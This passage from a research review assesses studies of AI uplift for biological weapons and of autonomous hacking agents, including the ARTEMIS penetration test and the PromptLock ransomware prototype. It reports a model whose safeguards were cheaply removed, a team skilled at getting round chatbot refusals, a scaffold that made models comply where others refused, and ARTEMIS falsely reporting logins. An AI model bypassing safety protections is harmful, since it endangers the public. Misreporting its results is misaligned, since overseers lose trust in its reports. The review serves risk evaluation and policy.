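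To score the results, the researchers privately wrote out several ways of obtaining the virus, listed the key information each required, and checked the chat logs against the list. No participant found everything needed for any route, though one came very close. With only 17 participants, this is weak reassurance, because the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs up to about 18%. The interval also assumes a random sample, which this wasn't.

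When participants missed something on the list, the researchers asked the Spicy model for it themselves and got it every time. They could cover a whole route in under an hour. This shows that the model contained the information, but the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore. The participants, who didn't, wasted a lot of time on references and facts the model had invented. ChemCrow's testers had found the same weakness in plain GPT-4.

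Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developer had safeguarded them. The experiment supports the claim about safeguards, since someone had removed them cheaply and the model then complied. The claim that future models will be capable enough for compliance to matter is a forecast based on the past improvement of AI systems.

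They proposed that a developer who released a model's weights, or let someone steal them, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever caused it, and should have to carry insurance. They modelled this on the rules for nuclear power plants, and expected insurers to charge more for models with greater biological ability.

### The missing search engine

Neither exercise had a comparison group that tried the same task without a chatbot. The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) called such a group a critical baseline that the classroom exercise lacked.

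The problem is easy to state with a little notation. Let *C* be the share of the necessary information that people find with a chatbot and a search engine, and *S* the share they find with a search engine alone. Then

uplift = *C* − *S*

The MIT exercises give some idea of *C* but don't measure *S*. Suppose *C* were 80%. If *S* were 20%, chatbots would be a serious problem. If *S* were also 80%, chatbots would have added nothing, and if *S* were 90%, they would have been a hindrance because of the time lost to invented references. The hackathon did compare the Base and Spicy models, but that measured only the effect of refusals.

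The bluntest version of this criticism came from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in the 2023 forum essay *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of bioweapons should show that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, and that lack of this information is what stops them from making such weapons. By this reasoning, preventing a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia explains it. After "a handful of Google searches", 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming material in the classroom paper was extremely easy to find.

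That isn't a baseline either, because 1a3orn had just read the paper and knew what to search for, much as the hackathon's researchers knew what to ask the Spicy model. Still, the burden of proof was on the people proposing the policy.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They wrote that a model saves non-experts from reading many sources and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that they weren't claiming it provides information people can't get otherwise. 1a3orn answered by rewriting their paragraph to describe an imaginary world in which Google search arrived in 2020 and the old alternative was printed journals. The argument worked just as well, and few people would conclude from it that search engines should be illegal.

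The parody is partly fair, but a tool can lower a barrier without deserving a ban, as search engines probably did. Researchers can measure how much chatbots lower it, and the paper's own claim needs the missing control group at least as much as the version its authors disowned. One author, posting on the forum LessWrong under the name "a g", accepted that the paper didn't really answer whether open models of the day were worse than internet search.

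A smaller dispute concerned the Spicy model, which the researchers had trained further on published virology papers. Critics asked why they blamed the model for information that came from those papers. The paper's November revision stated that this training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn objected that the revision contained no experiment to support the statement. The co-author replied that the team had been able to assess the effect, but the paper doesn't report the comparison.

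### From a plan to a pathogen

Even if a model measurably improved planning, most of the work would remain. Peppin and colleagues list the stages as malicious intent, an idea, biological data, a living organism, growth and testing, and release. Both exercises stopped before anyone made anything. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through a model with the later stages.

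*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains why the later stages are hard. Living organisms evolve and are sensitive to handling, so they behave unpredictably, and people learn to manage them through long trial and error. The article describes this skill as a greater barrier than obtaining the material. It also notes that terrorists have seldom used biological weapons and have used only basic ones.

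Gopal and colleagues estimated that up to 30,000 researchers could already assemble a virus of the kind in their exercise, and offered this as a sign of how accessible the tools had become. Peppin and colleagues cited a figure of 30,000 as a sign of how few people have the necessary skills and materials. Both readings are reasonable, since 30,000 people is a tiny share of humanity but a very large number to trust with the ability to cause a pandemic.

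As in chemistry, people who already have the practical skill may gain the most from a chatbot. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biology, took this view in *Scientists grapple with risk of artificial intelligence created pandemics*, an article from the news service Science Business. He said he was worried about scientists with doctorates gaining access to fields new to them, not about high school students. The classroom exercise excluded such scientists because it was meant to test people without training. The hackathon had some graduate students in synthetic biology, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

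Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, since the studies that did compare chatbots with the internet had found no statistically significant uplift. Those studies were small enough that they could easily have missed a real effect. They also tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The critics also have interests, since Peppin and some coauthors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models and would bear some of the cost of new restrictions.

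### Would a better test have been too dangerous?

The MIT researchers presented the classroom exercise as a warning, writing that the results were worrying enough to publish so that others could fix the problem. Such a warning doesn't usually need to wait for a controlled trial. The researchers also had a good reason not to test the whole process, since that would have meant helping untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. Gopal and colleagues wrote that it would be "recklessly irresponsible" to make a credible pandemic virus easier to obtain, so they chose one that would probably fail to spread.

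This argument justifies omitting a laboratory test, but not a baseline. The researchers could have given a second group the same task in the same room, with search engines but no chatbots. That group would not have made any pathogens, and the hazard would have been about the same as in the original exercise. A later randomised trial showed that even laboratory skill can be tested with harmless organisms.

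A one-hour class may have no control group for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time. That is acceptable for a class, but it becomes a problem when people cite the result as if it came from an experiment.

### What the hackathon paper held back

By October the group was withholding much more than it had in June. The main figure in the hackathon paper shows each piece of key information as a bubble, with a mark for every participant who found it, but the researchers removed the labels that identified each piece. They also left out the detailed chat logs and chose excerpts to avoid spreading hazardous details. Readers with a legitimate interest can request more logs, and the corresponding author, Esvelt, decides case by case.

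This comes closer than most of the hacking and chemistry papers to the standard Navaie later proposed. It states what the authors withheld, why, and how to get access, but it sets no date or condition for reviewing the decision to withhold it.

The redaction probably did deny an attacker something useful. The paper acknowledged that all the information for several routes was available in publications and online, but a checked list of which routes work is more useful than the separate sources because it saves a planner from dead ends. The redaction was somewhat less valuable because the same laboratory had already published the general method and cited the protocols in June.

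Keeping the checklist secret did moderate harm to the study's scientific value. Readers can see how many participants found each piece, but they can't judge whether the list was complete or the scoring fair. Esvelt wrote out the routes, made the checklist and drafted the paper, so an outside check would have been valuable. A specialist at another institution could have scored the logs in confidence and published only the totals. The secrecy also had one scientific advantage, because a control group could still attempt the task without having seen the answers.

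### How the press and Congress used the result

The classroom paper was published on 6 June 2023. Ten days later, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported the findings but cautioned that designing a virus on a screen is not the same as making one in a laboratory. Other accounts were less careful. Business Insider, crediting Axios, ran the headline *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023), although none of the four pathogens was new. The Decoder's headline was *AI chatbots allow amateurs to create pandemic viruses*. *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, said the students had shown that they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour.

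Some errors persisted. For example, Axios called the participants undergraduates, although the paper does not, and Peppin and colleagues did the same two years later.

The classroom paper soon reached Congress. On 22 June, Markey (2023), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, and his colleague Gary Peters asked the Government Accountability Office to study the harms of generative AI. They cited the paper in a footnote, next to the Coscientist preprint, to support the statement that AI could help create chemical and biological weapons. The paper was a minor part of the letter, which also covered scams, deepfakes and water supplies. In April 2025, the office published a report on the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

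*Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) describes two bills that Markey and the Republican Ted Budd introduced in July 2023. One would have had the health department assess the biological risks of AI, and the other would have had it prepare a strategy for them. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the risk-assessment bill as defunct. The senators reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025. Their announcement, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025), states that the MIT study found chatbots can help people without laboratory training "to develop viruses". Nobody in the study had developed anything, and larger studies with an internet baseline were available to cite by then.

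The paper's influence beyond Congress is harder to separate from other influences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits a news story in *Science*, and the many reports that followed, with helping to alert senior policymakers. It then mentions President Biden's executive order and the British prime minister's warnings before the November 2023 AI summit. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also told a Senate subcommittee in July about his company's own work on the subject, so the officials had several reasons to be concerned.

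1a3orn followed the citations in a policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI and found that many led back to the classroom exercise. The Center for AI Safety had also cited the exercise for the claim that chatbots give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Both centres, like SecureBio, had received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also funded the hackathon. 1a3orn suggested that the funder had either sincerely wanted to find out and overlooked the need for a control group, or paid for research to cite in support of a ban on open models. The same pattern would appear if the funder had supported people who already shared its worries. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the policy paper did not call for banning existing models.

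### A hazard in the headline

In both papers, the finding itself was the sensitive part. Someone who reads only that students with chatbots got a long way towards a pandemic virus in an hour learns where to look and that it might be worth trying. In Bostrom's terms, this is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, and removing labels from a figure reduces neither.

Gopal and colleagues supplied the best argument for taking the effects of publicity seriously. They wrote that chatbots matter even if the information is public, because "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." If so, publicity matters for the same reason. The headline claiming that amateurs can create pandemic viruses was wrong but no less encouraging for it, and it makes the task look easy to many more people than would ever have asked a chatbot.

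However, the idea was already circulating. OpenAI had published its own safety tests of GPT-4 that spring and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had warned that the model's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The paper added a vivid story and a university's name. No attack is known to be connected to it, but that is weak evidence that it was harmless, since such attacks are very rare and what attackers read seldom becomes public.

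The researchers could have taken their results privately to AI companies, DNA suppliers and governments. Esvelt has also used that route. In 2023 he helped prepare a physical demonstration of what ChatGPT had told him, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting, Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. The demonstration came from an expert, so it couldn't show what a novice would manage, but it informed officials without a press release. Esvelt has since shared some of his chatbot conversations with journalists and withheld others as too dangerous, and he wants companies to restrict more biological information to approved users. In August 2026 he was still warning the public, by then about viruses designed with AI, in GBH's *Human viruses created by AI* (2026).

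Private briefings would not have given the senators anything to cite, and public pressure may have been necessary for some of the policies. Even so, the abstract could have been different. It is all that many readers see, and it mentions the one-hour duration, the four pathogens and the help with suppliers. The statement that none of the four was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic comes several pages later, and the admission that this was a classroom exercise without rigorous records is in the methods section at the end. Including both in the abstract would have made the paper more accurate and the idea of using a chatbot this way less attractive, without withholding anything.

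## Controlled trials of AI help in biology

Several later trials had the comparison group that the MIT exercises lacked. Research institutes and companies ran most of them, sometimes with university partners.

### How trials measure uplift

Suppose 200 people who have never sewn try to make a shirt in a weekend. All of them can use the internet, and a researcher randomly picks 100 to also use a chatbot. Thirty people in the chatbot group finish a shirt, compared with 20 in the other group. The uplift, or difference between the groups' success rates, is 10 percentage points.

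If researchers assign people to groups at random, only luck can put most of the skilled ones in the same group, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much luck might matter. For the shirts, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) is −2 to +22 points. Because this range includes zero, the researcher would report no significant difference, although the chatbot may well have helped.

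Trials report uplift on different scales, which can make similar effects look very different. For the shirts:

difference = 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points

ratio of success rates = 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5

odds ratio = (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.7

The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so an odds ratio above 1 is always further from 1 than the plain ratio of success rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

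### RAND's planning exercise

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams of researchers play cultists, terrorists and mercenaries planning a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared 12 teams of three across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

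Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. One chatbot team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

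The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30. The *p*-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. A confidence interval calculated from the team scores in the report runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The chatbots didn't turn bad plans into good ones, since a satisfactory plan needed at least a 7. They may have helped a little, but a trial of 12 teams would probably have missed so small an effect.

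Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, whose results suggest that a team's members mattered more than the chatbot. Two of these teams had little experience of biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The other was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and came first with a score of 5.24, but its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of scientific papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

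One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore shows how much the chatbots helped with their safeguards on, but much less about the information the underlying models contained. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that this study and another from the same period should not be treated as conclusive and were more useful as guides to designing better studies. The chatbots date from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

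### Eight weeks in a laboratory

RAND's teams only wrote plans, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in the city for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

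The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in. Participants then worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

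The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them.

| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
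| Core: keeping cells alive | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5%, which was significant. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result could be due to chance. But people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, which makes a real benefit more likely.

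The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. These comparisons overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

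### What the laboratory trial could detect

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough participants to have 90% power to detect a gap that size. Since only about 6% of participants finished, the actual power was much lower. The researchers calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

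The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. The upper end of the interval for the core tasks is 6.9 points, well below the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. Mid-2025 models clearly didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. They might still have somewhat increased a small chance of success, which would matter for a weapon that could kill many people.

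The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Both the model group and the internet group rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

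Hong and colleagues used materials that don't cause disease, and kept the tasks separate so that they didn't form one continuous process. This made the trial less realistic. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work, especially the DNA task. A model might help more with the missing stages than with the practical ones, or novices might fail at the missing stages even with help. But both groups did the same tasks, so the comparison was still fair and the trial could properly test uplift with harmless materials.

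The group cites a few smaller or shorter laboratory studies. One, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with colleagues who had never done laboratory biology.

### Large gains on a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Participants answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks but no laboratory work. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which tests models and supplies training data, and at SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley.

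Ten people without a scientific background, including graduates in English and film, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one each. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. The abstract states that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large gain. The odds ratio's confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

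Two of the paper's claims need qualifying. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices up to an hour and a half. The abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but according to the results section, these participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. The suggested topics for those comments didn't include safeguards, so some participants may not have mentioned them.

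Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices sometimes trusted the models too little.

### How both trials can be right

The trials probably reached different results because they measured different things. Participants can succeed on a written test by copying out the model's answers, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Newer AI can't explain the difference, because both groups of researchers used models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones.

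The trials also differed in how well people did without AI. With only the internet, novices got about 5% of the computer-based tasks right, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet group kept their cells alive. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one task, and the internet group scored 58% on it, against 53% for the group with models. An accidental omission from the instructions makes this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the benefit of models elsewhere came from help with finding and understanding the right source.

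The trials' results also look further apart when the gains are compared as ratios rather than in points. Models raised accuracy in the computer trial by about 12 points, more than tripling a low score. In the laboratory, they raised success at keeping cells alive by 13.6 points, which increased an already high score by a quarter. The laboratory figure is much less certain, and the gains on the other laboratory tasks were smaller.

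A lack of information probably wasn't the main obstacle in the laboratory. If it had been, and if models had improved people's information as much as they improved the written answers, about 3.5 times as many people should have completed the core tasks, which is above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes from the two trials that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. People who have laboratory skills and lack only specific knowledge may gain the most, but neither trial tested them.

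### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the tests in the computer trial was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published in 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

Each question in the computer trial listed four to ten statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it identified all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, not far from guessing. Novices with models scored 27.7%, and experts scored 22.2%. This strict marking may exaggerate the ratio between the groups' scores, because it gives no credit for partial knowledge. But Zhang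 and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the novices with models did better on that measure too.

The questions are confidential. Zhang and colleagues could use them because SecureBio was a partner in the trial, and the participants agreed not to share them. At least some AI developers can also run the test, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for the questions that don't need images. It is less clear on what terms a university group could get access.

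Keeping the questions secret probably does little to hinder an attacker, because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Practical problems with expert-checked answers might still save an inexperienced laboratory some time. There is better evidence that secrecy helps keep the test results valid. A few participants in the computer trial found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of them early. A model could also learn published answers in training.

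Outsiders can compare the published scores, and the expert results look consistent, at 22.2% in the trial and 21.1% on the text-only questions. This is weak confirmation, because both figures may come from the same experts. Without the questions, outsiders cannot check whether the answers are right, or whether a clever reader could eliminate wrong statements without knowing virology. The faults in CVE-Bench's grader show that such errors occur even in careful work. Virologists with no connection to the test could review a random sample of questions in confidence and publish only the error rate, which would not help an attacker.

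### Newer models and company thresholds

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have since tested a pre-release model in a larger planning exercise, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The participants had a little relevant education, except in the nuclear scenarios, which required none. They planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

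The experts rated the instructions in some plans written with the model's help as good as an expert teacher's. But the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks, not biological ones. If they had tested only people who had the model, they would have seen alarming plans in several fields but couldn't have told how much the model had contributed.

Their design is weak at measuring how much the model improves an existing plan. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, and the researchers compared the two versions. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement might have come from the second day's work rather than the AI. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it doesn't have this problem.

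Such trials increasingly influence decisions about releasing models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one at Anthropic and none at six other developers. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections. Because the groups were so small, only a large effect would stand out from chance.

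Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) explains that a CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

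This is compatible with the laboratory trial. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after that trial ended, and the trial's wide intervals did not rule out a sizeable benefit even from the older models. Treating a model as dangerous is also a precaution, which a company can reasonably take on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to claim an effect. Anthropic put Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, in the same category after automated tests alone, without a trial on people. Hong and colleagues found that automated tests are a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, but such tests are quick. The laboratory results came out six months after the last session, when the companies had already released newer models.

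### Who ran the trials and what they released

| Trial | Who ran it | What they released | What they kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | RAND | Scoring method and every team's score | The plans and the names of the two models |
| Hong and colleagues | Active Site, with one author at the AI evaluator METR | Registered plans, analysis code and the criteria for success | The paper offers no access to participants' chat logs |
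| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley | Average scores, time limits and methods | Confidential questions and any operational detail |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Rules for choosing participants and measuring uplift | The full scoring guide, of which they printed a shortened sample |

RAND had good reason to withhold the attack plans, but hiding the models' names probably protected nobody. A reader would have learned at most which of two 2023 chatbots refused more often, and anyone could find that out by trying them. Without the names, other researchers can't judge how typical the chatbots were. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a test of GPT-4, although RAND tested two models and named neither.

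Zhang and colleagues discussed the hazard of their result more openly than most researchers. Citing Bostrom, they acknowledged that showing novices can perform like experts creates an attention hazard, but decided that governments and developers needed the warning. Leaving out operational details barely weakened their main finding, which depends on the difference between two groups' scores.

The laboratory trial was the most open of the four and also had the most outside advice on whether to publish. A ten-member advisory board, with experts in virology and national security, assessed the risks and authorised publication. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial and includes the companies that made the models. Those companies might welcome a finding that their products gave novices little help. But the researchers had registered their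 main measure in advance and assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI, which left a funder little opportunity to influence the result.

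## Observations outside the sandbox

Most of the hacking studies described so far used copies of systems that nobody depended on. A real network is larger and messier, and is not guaranteed to contain a flaw an agent can find. Three academic projects have since had effects outside the sandbox. Stanford researchers tested an agent on a working university network with the owner's consent. A New York University team accidentally set off a malware alert, and OpenAI models broke into another company while looking for the answers to a benchmark from Berkeley.

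### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents look for flaws in the same network, which connects about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university. The paper doesn't name the university, but Stanford's IT staff are thanked in its acknowledgements. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

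The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervising model assigns tasks to as many sub-agents as it needs, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. ARTEMIS can work for many hours because it periodically summarises its progress and starts fresh. The other agents in the study stopped much sooner, one of them in under 20 minutes. One version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

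Each valid flaw earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

score = Σ (complexity + severity)

Severity scores ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity scores were higher for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
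| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 4 of 7 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 in Cybench's agent | 4 of 5 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity or on the number of valid findings. But it was run only once, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

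ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. For example, it reported logging in to systems that had rejected it. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore noticing flaws rather than exploiting them. The Illinois group had found the same with GPT-4 in April 2024.

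### What the agents cost

The abstract of the ARTEMIS paper compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 variant, which used only GPT-5, came seventh. The variant that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

Cost per valid finding is a better comparison. The researchers scored only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run, and the professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, counting duplicates. At the hourly rates above, this gives

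ARTEMIS, mixed models: 10 × $59 ÷ 9 ≈ $66

ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only: 10 × $18 ÷ 6 ≈ $30

average professional: 10 × $60 ÷ 6.9 ≈ $87

best professional: 10 × $60 ÷ 13 ≈ $46

These figures don't account for the severity of the findings, the time needed to sort out the false ones, or the wages of the people who supervised the agents. A university would need that supervision, but a criminal who didn't care about breaking things could do without it, so the low prices are more realistic for attackers than for defenders.

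### Consent, supervision and release

Lin and colleagues took many more precautions than the Illinois group reported for its 2024 test on about 50 live websites. An ethics board approved the study. The university's disclosure policy gave testers legal protection and banned highly disruptive or destructive actions. A researcher watched every agent run and could stop it immediately, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted area. The university fixed all the flaws before the paper came out.

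These precautions made the test less realistic because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows what an agent can find on a real network, but not whether it could get past people who were trying to stop it.

The researchers published ARTEMIS's code and contrasted this decision with the Illinois group's. They gave four reasons for publishing: defenders as well as attackers can use the tool; it adds little risk, because similar tools exist and are easy to build; regulators need evidence; and other scientists should be able to repeat the work. They also noted that many organisations can afford neither professional testers, who are expensive, nor the best autonomous products, which are closed.

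The ARTEMIS researchers' own results weaken the argument that the tool adds little risk. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, against 38.6 and 19.4 in the other two scaffolds. Two other agents refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, never did. The researchers attributed this difference to the scaffold and its prompts. Anyone who downloads ARTEMIS may therefore get a more capable and more compliant agent. These comparisons rest on single runs, but they are the paper's best evidence of what the scaffold adds.

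A benchmark would not have shown most of these results. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's hacking puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the benchmark's own agent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. The ARTEMIS scaffold seems to help with long, disorderly tasks, which the puzzles don't test.

Responsible disclosure addressed the flaws, but it can't address ARTEMIS itself, for the reason Happe and colleagues gave about agents in general.

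### The ransomware that belonged to a university

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, August 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model carried out such an attack from start to finish in an isolated environment. The New York University team left out several features of real ransomware, such as the ability to spread between machines, and wrote in its disclosure statement that "no usable ransomware samples were released".

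Raz told CyberScoop that the team uploaded its ransomware program to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, during its final tests. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team did not clearly mark the upload as academic work. The security company ESET found the program there and could tell only that the uploader was in the United States.

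On 26 August, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET said it had seen no attacks and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished work. Some coverage omitted this caution. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild", a phrase security specialists use for malware circulating among real victims. iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed PromptLock to malicious actors.

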